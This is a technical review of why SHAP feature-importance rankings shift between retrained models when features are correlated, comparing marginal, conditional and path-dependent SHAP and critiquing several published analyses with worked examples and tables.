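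Column sampling, which limits each tree to a random fraction c of the features, also spreads the credit between A and B. Suppose that ties always go to A, so a tree uses B only when B is sampled and A is not. A then appears in a fraction c of the trees and B in a fraction c(1 − c), a ratio of 1/(1 − c). If the trees contribute equally, A's importance is twice B's when each tree samples half the columns and five times B's when it samples 80% of them.

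Caraker and colleagues attribute the concentration they observe in XGBoost to properties of real trees that the straight-line version leaves out. Thresholds produce less regular gains than straight lines do, a split at the top of a tree affects which features are useful below it, and column sampling gives some features more early splits by chance. Experiments are needed to determine whether these effects amount to a first-mover advantage.

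### Two experiments on first-mover bias

Caraker and colleagues varied the number of trees in boosted models. In a single model, the importance within a correlated group became steadily more concentrated as the number of trees grew. When they averaged independently trained models, the concentration stayed flat regardless of how many trees each had.

First-mover bias would produce this pattern, but so would fitting sampling noise. A boosted model with few trees has not fitted the small difference between two correlated features. As trees accumulate, the model fits more of that difference, including the part due to chance. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to hold the data fixed, force the first tree to split on a chosen feature, and check whether that feature ends up with more credit.

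The other experiment compared one very large model with other methods at five levels of correlation. Each dataset had 5,000 cases and 50 features, in ten groups of five. Every pair of features within a group had the same correlation, and the target was a weighted sum of the group averages plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Caraker and colleagues generated 50 datasets for each level. They measured stability as the average rank correlation between the importance rankings from every pair of datasets.

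The large model had about 15,000 trees in one sequence. The tuned model was the best of 30 candidates with different settings. The other two methods averaged SHAP values over separately trained models. One used 30 models that differed only in their seeds, and the other, DASH, used models that also had different settings. The table gives stability, with the root-mean-square prediction error in brackets.

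| Correlation within groups | Tuned model | Large model | Average over seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.972 (0.611) | 0.955 (0.772) | 0.975 (0.581) | 0.973 (0.606) |
| 0.5 | 0.974 (0.620) | 0.967 (0.768) | 0.979 (0.582) | 0.977 (0.596) |
| 0.7 | 0.967 (0.619) | 0.958 (0.758) | 0.978 (0.583) | 0.977 (0.595) |
| 0.9 | 0.958 (0.613) | 0.938 (0.733) | 0.978 (0.576) | 0.977 (0.591) |
| 0.95 | 0.952 (0.610) | 0.927 (0.728) | 0.980 (0.575) | 0.977 (0.591) |

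The large model is the least stable at every correlation level, and Caraker and colleagues take this as strong evidence that sequential training is a main cause. But the large model also predicts much worse. At a correlation of 0.9, its error is 0.733, compared with 0.591 for DASH. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the avoidable part of the squared error is about 0.29 for the large model and 0.10 for DASH. A model with that much avoidable error might well have unstable importances for reasons unrelated to which feature came first.

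The large model is also the least stable when the features are uncorrelated and first-mover bias should not operate. Its stability is 0.017 below the tuned model's at a correlation of 0, 0.007 below at 0.5, and 0.020 below at 0.9. The large model's own stability rises between 0 and 0.5, so the monotonic decline that Caraker and colleagues describe fits their data only from 0.5 upward.

The stability scores are also hard to interpret because they cover all 50 features. If the ten groups always ranked in the same order but the five features within each group came out in random order, the expected score would be 0.990, which is higher than every score in the table. Reordering within a group barely lowers the score, and the differences in the table largely reflect features from different groups changing places.

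The coefficient of variation of the importances within each group gives clearer support. It is their standard deviation divided by their mean, so it is higher when importance is spread less evenly. For the large model it rises at every step, from 0.170 at a correlation of 0 to 0.277 at 0.95, while for DASH it stays between 0.153 and 0.175. At zero correlation the large model's value is close to the others, so poor accuracy alone did not make its credit much more uneven. However, least squares would also spread credit less evenly as correlation rose, since in groups of five the standard errors of its coefficients are about 2.8 times as large at a correlation of 0.9 as at 0. The trend therefore shows that correlation increases concentration, but not how much the sequence of trees adds.

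Two further results make it less likely that poor accuracy explains the whole gap. On a real dataset of superconductors' critical temperatures, the large model's error was only about 1.5% higher than the tuned model's (9.36 against 9.22), yet its stability was 0.721 against 0.840. In the simulated data, at a correlation of 0.9, random forests had a larger error (0.957) than the large boosted model but a stability of 0.978, as high as that of the averaging methods. High error therefore does not always make rankings unstable, although a forest that smooths too much may behave differently from a boosted model that fits noise. Tuning the large model's depth and learning rate raised its stability from 0.938 to 0.948, about halfway to that of the tuned smaller model.

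Caraker and colleagues also cite the near-equal stability of the two averaging methods as evidence that independence between models is what matters. But averaging reduces variation from any source that differs between the models, so its success does not show which source was responsible.

Boosting distinguishes between correlated features when only one of them matters. In another simulation, the target depended on one feature, and a second, irrelevant feature had a correlation of 0.9 with the first. The irrelevant feature received 6.8% of the importance in the tuned model and 8.4% in the large model, and the relevant feature always ranked first. The choice between features is arbitrary only when they have similar predictive value, which correlation alone does not guarantee.

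### The predicted importance ratio

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues predict how lopsided a boosted model should be. Suppose that the first tree splits on x₁, and that both features have a variance of 1. The part of x₂ that x₁ does not already account for is x₂ − ρx₁, which has a variance of 1 − ρ². They assume that in later trees the two features win splits in the proportion 1 to 1 − ρ². Over T trees,

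splits on x₁ = T / (2 − ρ²)

splits on x₂ = (1 − ρ²)T / (2 − ρ²).

If a feature's SHAP importance is proportional to its number of splits, then

importance of x₁ / importance of x₂ = 1 / (1 − ρ²).

The ratio is 1 for uncorrelated features, 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9 and 10.3 at 0.95. It has the same formula as the variance inflation factor (VIF) for two features, but the VIF describes how coefficients vary between samples, while this ratio describes a single fitted model.

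The proof assistant Lean verifies that the ratio follows from the split counts, but the split counts are assumptions. Boosting always chooses the split with the largest gain and does not allocate splits in proportion to the remaining variance. The derivation also assumes that x₁ keeps its full signal in every later tree, although earlier trees have already fitted part of it.

Caraker and colleagues compared the prediction with split counts from 100-tree XGBoost models trained on 2,000 cases with ten features in two groups of five. The ratios below come from 30 seeds at each setting. The bottom row includes their correction for trees with a single split.

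| Tree depth | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (single split) | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |
| Predicted, 1/(1 − ρ²) | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Corrected for single splits | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.45 | 2.06 | 2.35 |

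At a correlation of 0.95, the measured ratios are between 1.3 and 2.6, while the predicted ratio is 10.3. At a correlation of 0.3, the measured ratios are higher than predicted at every tree depth. Trees of depth 10 already have a ratio of 2.23 at this lower correlation, so most of their imbalance has little to do with correlation. At depth 3, the ratio hardly changes with correlation, which Caraker and colleagues attribute to the lower splits of each tree spreading across the group of correlated features.

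The correction reflects how little a single split can capture. If a normally distributed feature with variance 1 is divided at its average, the mean of the upper half is √(2/π) and the mean of the lower half is −√(2/π). A tree that predicts these two values captures 2/π, or about 64%, of the feature's variance. Putting this fraction into the formula gives

1 / (1 − (2/π)ρ²),

which comes close to the single-split measurements at high correlations. It also removes the headline result that the ratio grows without limit. As the correlation approaches 1, the corrected ratio approaches 2.75.

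The correction works less well for deeper trees. For depth 6, Caraker and colleagues fit a fraction of 0.60, which gives a ratio of 1.06 at a correlation of 0.3, but they measured 1.65. For depth 10 they give no fit, because the ratio barely depends on correlation.

These models also used a learning rate of 1, so each tree's output entered the model at full size. The derivation assumes a small learning rate, and XGBoost's default is 0.3, so the measured ratios may not hold for models trained with ordinary settings. Split counts are also only a rough guide to SHAP importance. On a breast-cancer dataset, the SHAP importance per split varied between features by about 35% of its average for single-split trees and 66% for trees of depth 6. Caraker and colleagues describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction, but at a correlation of 0.95 it predicts a value about four or more times as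 large as every measurement.

### Neural networks

A neural network starts from random weights, and gradient descent changes them step by step to reduce the prediction error. A linear model trained the same way shows why the starting weights can still influence the final ones. In the example with a correlation of 0.99, the error in the sum w₁ + w₂ shrinks 199 times faster than the error in the difference w₁ − w₂, because the valley is that much steeper across than along.

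Suppose training starts from weights of (0.5, −0.3), with a dataset large enough for the noise to average out. By the time the error in the sum has fallen to 1% of its starting value, the error in the difference has fallen by only 2.3%. The weights are then about (1.38, 0.60), accuracy is close to the best possible, and x₁ has 2.3 times the importance of x₂. Starting from (−0.3, 0.5) swaps the two importances. Training the linear model for long enough would remove the difference between the weights, unless the features are exact duplicates, in which case it never changes. Networks with hidden layers can also settle into different solutions with similar error, so longer training may not make them agree.

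In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed tested how much such choices affect explanations. They trained networks with identical architectures on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, changing the random seed, the order of the training data or the rate of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. They trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks had produced a given explanation. Their consistency score is 100% when the classifier does no better than chance and 0% when it is always right.

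The neural networks scored about 33% on average, and support vector machines scored 94%. Training a support vector machine minimizes a bowl-shaped function, so the seed and the order of the data matter little. For four digit-recognition networks that differed only in their seeds, the classifier identified which network had produced a SHAP explanation 97% to 98% of the time. Networks of this kind averaged 99.2% accuracy, varying by only about 0.04 percentage points between seeds. Neighbouring pixels are usually correlated, so redundancy is a plausible cause of the differences in explanations, but the experiment did not isolate it. The score is also strict, because a small, consistent difference in a few pixels is enough to tell two networks apart even if their most important pixels are the same.

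Neural networks may be more sensitive than boosted trees on tabular data too. On the breast-cancer data, Caraker and colleagues found that 87% of feature pairs often changed order across 20 networks, compared with 37% across XGBoost models, although the training rows changed along with the seeds.

### Seeds, samples and settings

A random seed matters only if the algorithm makes random choices. XGBoost's main random choices are row sampling, which draws a new subset of the training cases for each boosting round, and column sampling, which draws a subset of the features for each tree, each level of a tree or each split. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models with different seeds and both kinds of sampling switched off, and all 50 produced identical rankings.

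They call this setting unusual because they give XGBoost's default row-sampling rate as 0.8. In the XGBoost documentation, the default is 1, meaning every row is used, and the defaults for all three kinds of column sampling are also 1. An analyst who changes only the seed and keeps the default settings therefore gets the same model each time.

This affects the sample code in *The Attribution Impossibility*. The code trains 25 models that differ only in the seed, averages their SHAP importances, and flags a pair of features as unstable if the average gap between their importances is small relative to its variation across models. With default settings the 25 models are identical, so the variation is zero. The test statistic divides by that variation, so it becomes infinite or extremely large for any two features with different importances. The code would report no unstable pairs, however collinear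 the data. The paper's survey of public datasets does not have this problem because it set both row and column sampling to 0.8.

Training twice with identical settings can produce slightly different models. XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions* attributes these differences to the way distributed systems divide the data and to the order in which parallel threads add numbers, which changes the rounding. The documentation of H2O, another machine-learning platform, likewise describes its boosting as deterministic for a fixed seed, except for rounding errors. These differences are usually too small to notice in the predictions, but a rounding error could in principle determine which of two tied features the model uses. According to H2O's documentation, early stopping, which ends training when the error on a validation set stops improving, can also produce a different model if the validation set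 changes.

A deterministic algorithm will still give a different model when the data change. Caraker and colleagues fixed the seed, switched off row sampling and trained 50 models on different random 80% subsets of the rows. The order of 45 feature pairs reversed in more than 10% of cases, compared with 67 pairs when the data stayed the same and XGBoost sampled the rows internally. Adding a new quarter's customers or correcting a data file can therefore change a ranking that was reproducible on the old data.

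Tuning also adds variation. In the simulations of first-mover bias, the candidate models ranged in depth from 3 to 12, in learning rate from 0.01 to 0.3, and in column-sampling rate from 0.1 to 0.5. Caraker and colleagues combined seven datasets with seven model seeds at a correlation of 0.9 to separate the effects of data and training. For the tuned model, the model seed accounted for 41% of the variation in feature importance and the dataset for 38%, with the rest due to interactions and noise. The tuned model is the best of 30 candidates, so a new seed can also change which settings are selected. The 41% may therefore include the effect of different settings as well as randomness within a single training run.

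## Two ways to treat an unknown feature

Retraining can move SHAP credit between redundant features while the predictions hardly change. How far the credit moves depends on how SHAP fills in the features it treats as unknown. Marginal SHAP values depend on which of the redundant columns the model uses, but conditional SHAP gives almost the same values to two models that agree on realistic data. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether conditional SHAP is an improvement, because it also gives credit to features the model never uses.

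### The two value functions

Let S be the set of known features, x_S their values in the case at hand, and R the remaining features. The two rules are

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

where E stands for an average over the values of X_R. In the marginal rule that average covers all cases. In the conditional rule it covers only cases that share the known values.

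Suppose a tumour's radius is 20 millimetres and its perimeter is unknown. Marginal SHAP runs the model with the perimeter of every tumour in the background data, including some of 65 millimetres. Conditional SHAP uses only perimeters that occur with a radius of 20, which are all close to 126.

Marginal SHAP takes all the unknown values from the same background row, so the unknown features stay correlated with one another but not with the known ones. An older method, Quantitative Input Influence, instead draws each unknown feature separately, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) explain in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*.

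The two rules give the same value when every feature is known and when none is, so the total credit is the same and they differ only in how they divide it among the features.

### The conditional values of a linear model

Take the model f(x) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 and have correlation ρ. For such features, the average of x₂ among cases with a given x₁ is ρx₁, and the reverse holds too. The four coalitions are worth

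v(none) = 0

v(x₁ known) = b₁x₁ + ρb₂x₁

v(x₂ known) = ρb₁x₂ + b₂x₂

v(both) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

With two players both Shapley weights are ½, so

φ₁ = ½ [b₁x₁ + ρb₂x₁] + ½ [b₁x₁ − ρb₁x₂]
= b₁x₁ + ½ρ(b₂x₁ − b₁x₂).

The term b₁x₁ is the marginal SHAP value, and the rest is attribution transferred between the features. Feature 1 gains half the expected value of feature 2's term given x₁, and loses half the expected value of its own term given x₂. Feature 2's attribution changes by the opposite amount, so the sum stays the same. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) derives the equivalent for any number of normally distributed features.

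The table applies the formula to the two-feature example with a correlation of 0.99, for a case where both features equal 1. All four models predict 2.

| Coefficients | Marginal SHAP, x₁ and x₂ | Conditional SHAP, x₁ and x₂ | Ratio of global importance, marginal | Ratio of global importance, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.000 and 1.000 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1.005 and 0.995 | 3 : 1 | 1.02 : 1 |
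| (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.995 and 1.005 | 1 : 3 | 1 : 1.02 |
| (2, 0) | 2.0 and 0.0 | 1.010 and 0.990 | all x₁ | 1.04 : 1 |

Swapping the coefficients 1.5 and 0.5 swaps the marginal values, but it moves the conditional values by only 0.01. For this case the gap between the two conditional values is

φ₁ − φ₂ = (b₁ − b₂)(1 − ρ),

so the correlation shrinks whatever gap the coefficients create. At a correlation of 0.5 the gap is half the marginal one. For exact duplicates it is zero.

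### Why the conditional values barely move

The conditional rule averages the model's output only over combinations of feature values that occur together in the data. If two models give the same output on all such combinations, every coalition has the same value under both, so their Shapley values are also the same. A difference in coefficients changes the attributions only if it changes predictions on these combinations.

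When two models' predictions differ a little, their conditional SHAP values can differ a little too. The mean squared differences in these values, summed over all features, are at most the mean squared difference between the predictions. To see why, let g be the difference between the two models' outputs. By additivity, the differences between their SHAP values are the SHAP values of g. Revealing the features one at a time, in any order, revises the expected value of g at each step. These revisions are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up to the variance of g, which is at most its mean square. The SHAP values average the revisions over all orders, and averaging cannot increase the total.

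Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) prove this bound in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*. They also show that no such bound holds in general for marginal values when the features are dependent. In the example, the predictions of models (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) differ by 0.14 in root mean square. The conditional value of x₁ differs between the models by 0.07 and the marginal value by 1.

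Accuracy therefore limits how much two models' conditional SHAP values can differ, but not how much their marginal ones can. If each model has a mean squared error within ε of the best possible predictor's, their predictions differ by at most 2√ε in root mean square, and so do their conditional SHAP values. That limit is 0.14 for ε = 0.005, but for less accurate models with ε = 0.1 it is 0.63, which is large compared with SHAP values of about 1. The limit applies to an average over cases, so the SHAP values for an unusual patient can differ by more.

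Miroshnikov and colleagues add that when the noise is independent of the features, the conditional values of the best predictor equal those of the target. On this reading, a conditional explanation describes how the features relate to the outcome, and any sufficiently accurate model can be used to estimate that relationship.

### Credit for a feature the model never uses

Conditional SHAP gives x₂ 0.99 of the 2 points in the model with coefficients (2, 0), even though that model does not use x₂. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) has a simpler example. Two features are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, and the model returns the value of the first. When both are 1, conditional SHAP gives each feature 0.25, while marginal SHAP gives the first 0.5 and the second 0.

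This does not contradict the dummy property of the Shapley value. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the property applies to the value function, and in the conditional game the unused feature adds something because knowing it changes the expected prediction. They want an attribution method to satisfy a stricter axiom, under which any feature that cannot change the model's output gets zero. They tested a lasso model of diabetes progression in 442 patients, which kept only three of its ten features, and conditional SHAP also gave credit to the other seven.

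Chen and colleagues found the same in survey data on 25,535 Americans. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the features being explained, but not to the model, conditional SHAP gave it credit and gave the other features less.

Conditional SHAP can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use, and whether this is a defect depends on the question. Kumar and colleagues cite redlining, the refusal of loans to people in certain neighbourhoods. A model that uses postcodes can discriminate by race without taking race as an input, and conditional SHAP would give race some credit. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor checking that a model ignores a protected feature could see a large conditional value and wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

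The division of credit also depends on how many redundant columns the analyst includes. Suppose a model flags a patient only if two independent yes-or-no tests, A and B, are both positive, and each test is positive half the time. For a patient with two positive results, A and B each get 0.375. If the analyst adds a column C that duplicates B, the formula that Kumar and colleagues derive gives 0.417 for A and 0.167 each for B and C. The model's output is the same, but A now ranks well above B instead of tying with it. Even in a linear model, each of two duplicates gets half the credit, so a strong signal spread over several columns can rank below a weaker one in a single column.

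Finally, conditional SHAP can hide which feature a model relies on, and this may matter when the model is in use. If the device that measures x₂ fails, a model with coefficients (2, 0) is unaffected and one with (0, 2) is useless. Conditional SHAP gives the two models almost identical values, while marginal SHAP credits only the feature each model uses.

### Estimating the missing values

Exact conditional SHAP values require the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones, for every possible set of known features. With d features there are 2ᵈ such sets, or about a million for 20 features. An analyst has to estimate these distributions from data, which introduces some error, whereas marginal SHAP needs only a sample of background rows.

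The most direct method averages the model's output over the training cases that match the known values exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can fail with continuous measurements, because the only matching case is often the one being explained. The first feature added then gets the whole difference from the average prediction and the others get nothing, so averaging over all orders gives every feature an equal share. These equal shares are stable across retrained models but contain no information about the features. Accepting near matches avoids this, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the attributions then depended on the tolerance, which they had no principled way to choose.

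Other methods assume a shape for the distribution or learn one. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) extends Lundberg and Lee's sampling method to dependent features. According to Chen and colleagues, the extended method draws the unknown values from a multivariate normal distribution, from a more flexible version that lets individual features have other shapes, or from similar cases in the data. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye and colleagues (2020) train an autoencoder, a type of neural network, to learn the distribution.

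A wrong assumption about the distribution can bias the result even with unlimited data. The earlier round tumours have radii of 10 to 20 millimetres, and the correlation between radius and area is 0.996. Even so, assuming a normal distribution means predicting the area from the radius along a straight line, which gives 1,204 square millimetres at a radius of 20 instead of the true 1,257.

El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues (2026) take the normal-distribution approach in *Corr-SHAP*. They estimate the correlations with a Ledoit–Wolf estimator, which pulls noisy estimates towards a simpler pattern, and by default they replace the unknown features with their conditional averages. This is exact for linear models but only approximate for the XGBoost models they explain, because the average of a tree's outputs differs from its output at the average input. They also sample coalitions of highly correlated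 features less often and reweight the results to correct for this.

The clearest test by El Hamdi and colleagues had 1,000 cases and ten features. The first four features formed a chain with correlations above 0.99, and the target depended only on the sign of x₁. Corr-SHAP spread the credit over all four, while TreeSHAP concentrated it on x₁ or x₂, which they describe as instability. But a large share for x₁ is correct if the question is which features the target depends on.

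El Hamdi and colleagues trained one model per dataset, so their results do not show how Corr-SHAP behaves when a model is retrained. The lower variance they report is variance from sampling coalitions. They also count close agreement with Kernel SHAP as a success, though Kernel SHAP estimates marginal values. When features are strongly correlated, a method that closely matches Kernel SHAP cannot also be estimating conditional values.

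### Inputs that never occur

Marginal SHAP needs no model of the data, but it runs the explained model on combinations of feature values that may be impossible. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset with x₁, x₂ and a third column that holds their product. When x₁ and x₂ are known and the third is not, marginal SHAP fills in the third from the background data, and that value is almost never the product of x₁ and x₂. The training data contain no cases like this, so the explained model's output depends on how it extrapolates.

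An invented rule shows how such answers enter the explanation. Suppose a model of round tumours adds 10 points to the risk score when the radius is above 18 millimetres and the perimeter is below 75. No tumour satisfies both conditions, so the rule never affects a real prediction. For a patient with a radius of 19, when only the radius is known, about a fifth of the background rows have a perimeter below 75, so the rule adds about 2 points to the average score. It adds nothing when the perimeter is known, with or without the radius. The rule therefore contributes about +1 to the Shapley value for radius and −1 to the value for perimeter. Miroshnikov and colleagues use a function of this kind, which is zero on all real data, to prove that marginal values can differ between models that make identical predictions on real data.

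People can exploit the same gap deliberately. Slack and colleagues, whom Kumar and colleagues cite, built models that discriminated on realistic cases but not on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP generates, so that the explanations did not reveal the discrimination.

The marginal values for (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) in the earlier table differ because the models themselves differ, not because of any such trick.

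### The dispute over what to explain

Aas and colleagues treat the marginal calculation as an approximation to Lundberg and Lee's original, conditional definition of SHAP. They warn that assuming that features are independent "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model. Chen and colleagues report that Frye and colleagues object to marginal SHAP because it evaluates models on "impossible data points".

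Janzing and colleagues hold that the approximation was the right definition all along. Their argument starts from a distinction between a feature of the world and the number that someone enters into a program. In the world, a tumour's radius and perimeter change together. In the program, an analyst can change one number and leave the other alone, and the output responds only to the numbers entered. To find the effect of an input, one should therefore set it to its value without letting the other inputs adjust. In the notation of causal inference this is

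E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ],

where Y is the program's output and "do" means setting a value as opposed to observing it. The right-hand side is the marginal value function, which is why the SHAP library calls it interventional. The argument requires no knowledge of what causes what outside the computer. Janzing and colleagues accordingly regard attempts to "improve" SHAP with better conditional estimates, including the one by Aas and colleagues, as flawed.

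So when Aas and colleagues call marginal values wrong, they mean that they are inaccurate estimates of conditional values, and more accurate computation cannot settle which kind to use. Chen and colleagues propose choosing based on the purpose of the explanation. An explanation can be "true to the model", crediting the inputs that the model uses, or "true to the data", crediting all the features that carry the information.

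They support this with two experiments. In one, a logistic regression predicted loan defaults. For each applicant, Chen and colleagues ranked the features by SHAP value and set the top ones to their averages, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. But setting a feature to its average in such a model lowers the log-odds by exactly its marginal SHAP value, so no other ranking could have lowered them faster. The experiment therefore illustrates the definition but offers little independent evidence for it. An applicant may also be unable to change one feature without changing correlated ones.

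The other experiment is stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients, chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and defined the outcome as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then trained a lasso and ranked the genes by global importance. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 true genes than marginal SHAP did. The lasso can drop a relevant gene in favour of a correlated neighbour, and marginal SHAP then gives the relevant gene no credit, while conditional SHAP gives some to both. This is useful to a laboratory choosing genes to test. But conditional SHAP also credits neighbours that have no effect, so it would be a poor guide to which single gene matters.

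Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22" because conditional values need extra modelling and depend on the list of features, while marginal values depend on the model's behaviour outside the data. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the theorem that the Shapley value is unique cannot justify any one value function, since many value functions each produce their own Shapley values. They recommend Baseline Shapley, which replaces unknown features with their values in one chosen reference case. This removes the averaging but still breaks correlations between features, and it makes the explanation depend on the reference.

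Recent work has not resolved the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) recommends marginal SHAP for sparse models and conditional SHAP for highly correlated inputs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as "a source of controversy" and compares both versions on four prediction tasks from US census data. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues in its title that measuring the importance of several features together needs causal context.

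Kumar and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal that used causal knowledge. If one redundant feature is known to cause the other, the calculation considers only orders in which the cause is added first, so the cause gets all of the shared credit. They object that the result depends heavily on what the analyst already believes. The method also wouldn't help with a tumour's radius and perimeter, since neither causes the other.

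### What path-dependent TreeSHAP computes

Without background data, TreeSHAP works down from the top of the tree. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that the case takes. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by its share of the training cases at that split. This path-dependent rule was meant to approximate conditional SHAP, but it is neither marginal nor conditional. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) sets out the rule exactly.

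*Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) attributes the mismatch to a hidden assumption that the feature used at a split is independent of the others. In an invented example of the effect, a model returns 1 if a tumour's radius and perimeter are both large, and 0 otherwise. In the training data, 45% of tumours are large on both measures, 45% on neither, 5% only on radius and 5% only on perimeter. One tree splits on radius and then, among tumours with a large radius, on perimeter. Another tree does the reverse, and both give the same output for every possible input.

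For a tumour that is large on both measures, the prediction is 1 and the average is 0.45. If only the perimeter is known, the conditional value is 0.9, because 90% of tumours with a large perimeter also have a large radius. The tree that splits on radius first gives 0.5, because it gives each branch a weight of one half, its share of all training cases, even though a large perimeter makes a large radius more likely. If only the radius is known, the same tree gives 0.9, because only cases with a large radius reach the second split.

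| Value function | Only radius known | Only perimeter known | SHAP, radius | SHAP, perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Conditional | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Path-dependent, radius split first | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.075 |
| Path-dependent, perimeter split first | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.475 |

The path-dependent rule accounts for correlation in only one direction, from the upper splits to the lower ones. The two trees get opposite rankings, though the features tie under both true value functions. The two possible first splits reduce the error equally in this example, so a tie-breaking rule would decide which feature SHAP ranks first.

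Filom and colleagues prove the general point with a similar pair of trees and show that more data does not bring the path-dependent values closer to either definition. The values do match the marginal ones when the features are independent. When features are correlated, retraining can change the path-dependent TreeSHAP values even if the model still computes the same function. Marginal SHAP does not have this source of instability. A large ensemble may average out some of it because its trees split on features in different orders.

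### Whether conditional SHAP escapes the instability

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues argue that switching to conditional SHAP does not help when two correlated features have equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal structure. Their proof applies the earlier swapping argument to conditional SHAP. Exchanging the two features' roles in a model reverses their ranking under any value function and leaves the expected error unchanged.

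As a statement about order, this is correct whenever some model gives the two features unequal credit. The exception is exact duplicates, to which conditional SHAP always gives equal values. In the linear example with normally distributed features, one can even say how often the order changes. For any coefficients,

mean square of φ₁ − mean square of φ₂ = (b₁² − b₂²)(1 − ρ²).

The right-hand side is positive exactly when b₁ is larger than b₂ in absolute value, so conditional SHAP ranks the two features in the same order as marginal SHAP in every retrained model, and the two methods have the same flip rate.

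The size of the gap between the two features differs between marginal and conditional values. In the earlier example with 400 training cases, the marginal importance ratio reaches 3:1 in about one sample in six, but the conditional ratio for a model with a 3:1 marginal ratio is only 1.02:1. A bar chart would show one dominant feature with marginal values and two bars of almost the same length with conditional values.

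Conditional SHAP also makes comparisons with features outside the pair more stable. If the model has a third, independent feature with a coefficient of 1.5, marginal SHAP ranks x₁ or x₂ above it in about one sample in six. Conditional SHAP gives x₁ and x₂ each an importance equivalent to a coefficient of about 1, so it ranks the third feature first almost every time. However, a reader could miss that x₁ and x₂ together account for more of the prediction than the third feature does.

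Caraker and colleagues conclude from an experiment that conditional SHAP offers no advantage at the point where rankings become unstable, but the experiment contains no conditional values and so cannot support that conclusion. They fixed the correlation at 0.9, varied the difference between the two features' true coefficients, and trained 20 XGBoost models at each setting. They then compared flip rates under what they call marginal and interventional SHAP. The library's interventional mode is marginal SHAP, and the column labelled marginal probably holds path-dependent values. They do warn that the interventional mode "does not exactly implement causal/conditional SHAP".

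The numbers are also less decisive than they look. With coefficients of 1.05 and 0.95, the flip rates were 47.9% and 33.7%. If the flip rate is the share of model pairs that disagree, these rates correspond to splits of 7–13 and 4–16 among the 20 models, a difference of three models. With coefficients of 1.1 and 0.9, both rates were zero, and Caraker and colleagues infer a sharp threshold from this. But another table in the same paper gives a flip rate of 48% for the same correlation and the same difference in coefficients.

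A proper test would retrain a model many times, estimate conditional values for each version, and compare the gaps as well as the order. Neither Caraker and colleagues nor El Hamdi and colleagues did this, so it is unclear how small the remaining gap would be for boosted trees, whose avoidable error can be much larger than in the linear example.

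## How often rankings change on retraining, and why

A SHAP ranking can change without retraining, sometimes just because a repeated explanation uses different background rows. Collinearity matters a great deal for some ranking changes and little for others, so a reported rate of instability means little unless we know what varied between the runs.

### Five sources of change

| What varies | What stays fixed | What differs as a result |
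|---|---|---|
| Random seed of the training run | Data and settings | The model |
| Training rows | Algorithm and settings | The model |
| Random draws inside the SHAP estimator | Model, case and background data | The estimate of the same SHAP values |
| Background data | Model and case | The SHAP values themselves |
| Explanation method | Model and case | The quantity the method measures |

Changing the random seed and changing the training rows both lead to a different fitted model with nearly the same error. An experiment can separate the two effects only if it holds one of them fixed.

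Estimators such as Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, are subject to sampling error. Kernel SHAP evaluates a limited number of coalitions (subsets of the features), called the budget, and fits a weighted regression to the results. With 15 features there are 32,766 coalitions, excluding the empty and full ones. With a budget of 1,200, Kernel SHAP evaluates the 30 coalitions that include or omit exactly one feature and the 210 that include or omit exactly two, then draws the other 960 at random from the rest.

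Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, in *Shaping Up SHAP*, explained the same case from a dry bean dataset three times with identical settings, and the four features in the explanation were not the same each time. They trace this to the random draws of coalitions. Their version fills each layer of coalitions before it starts the next, so with 15 features and a budget of exactly 240 coalitions it makes no random draws. The result is repeatable but can still be inaccurate, because this version always leaves out the same coalitions. TreeSHAP has no sampling error of this kind.

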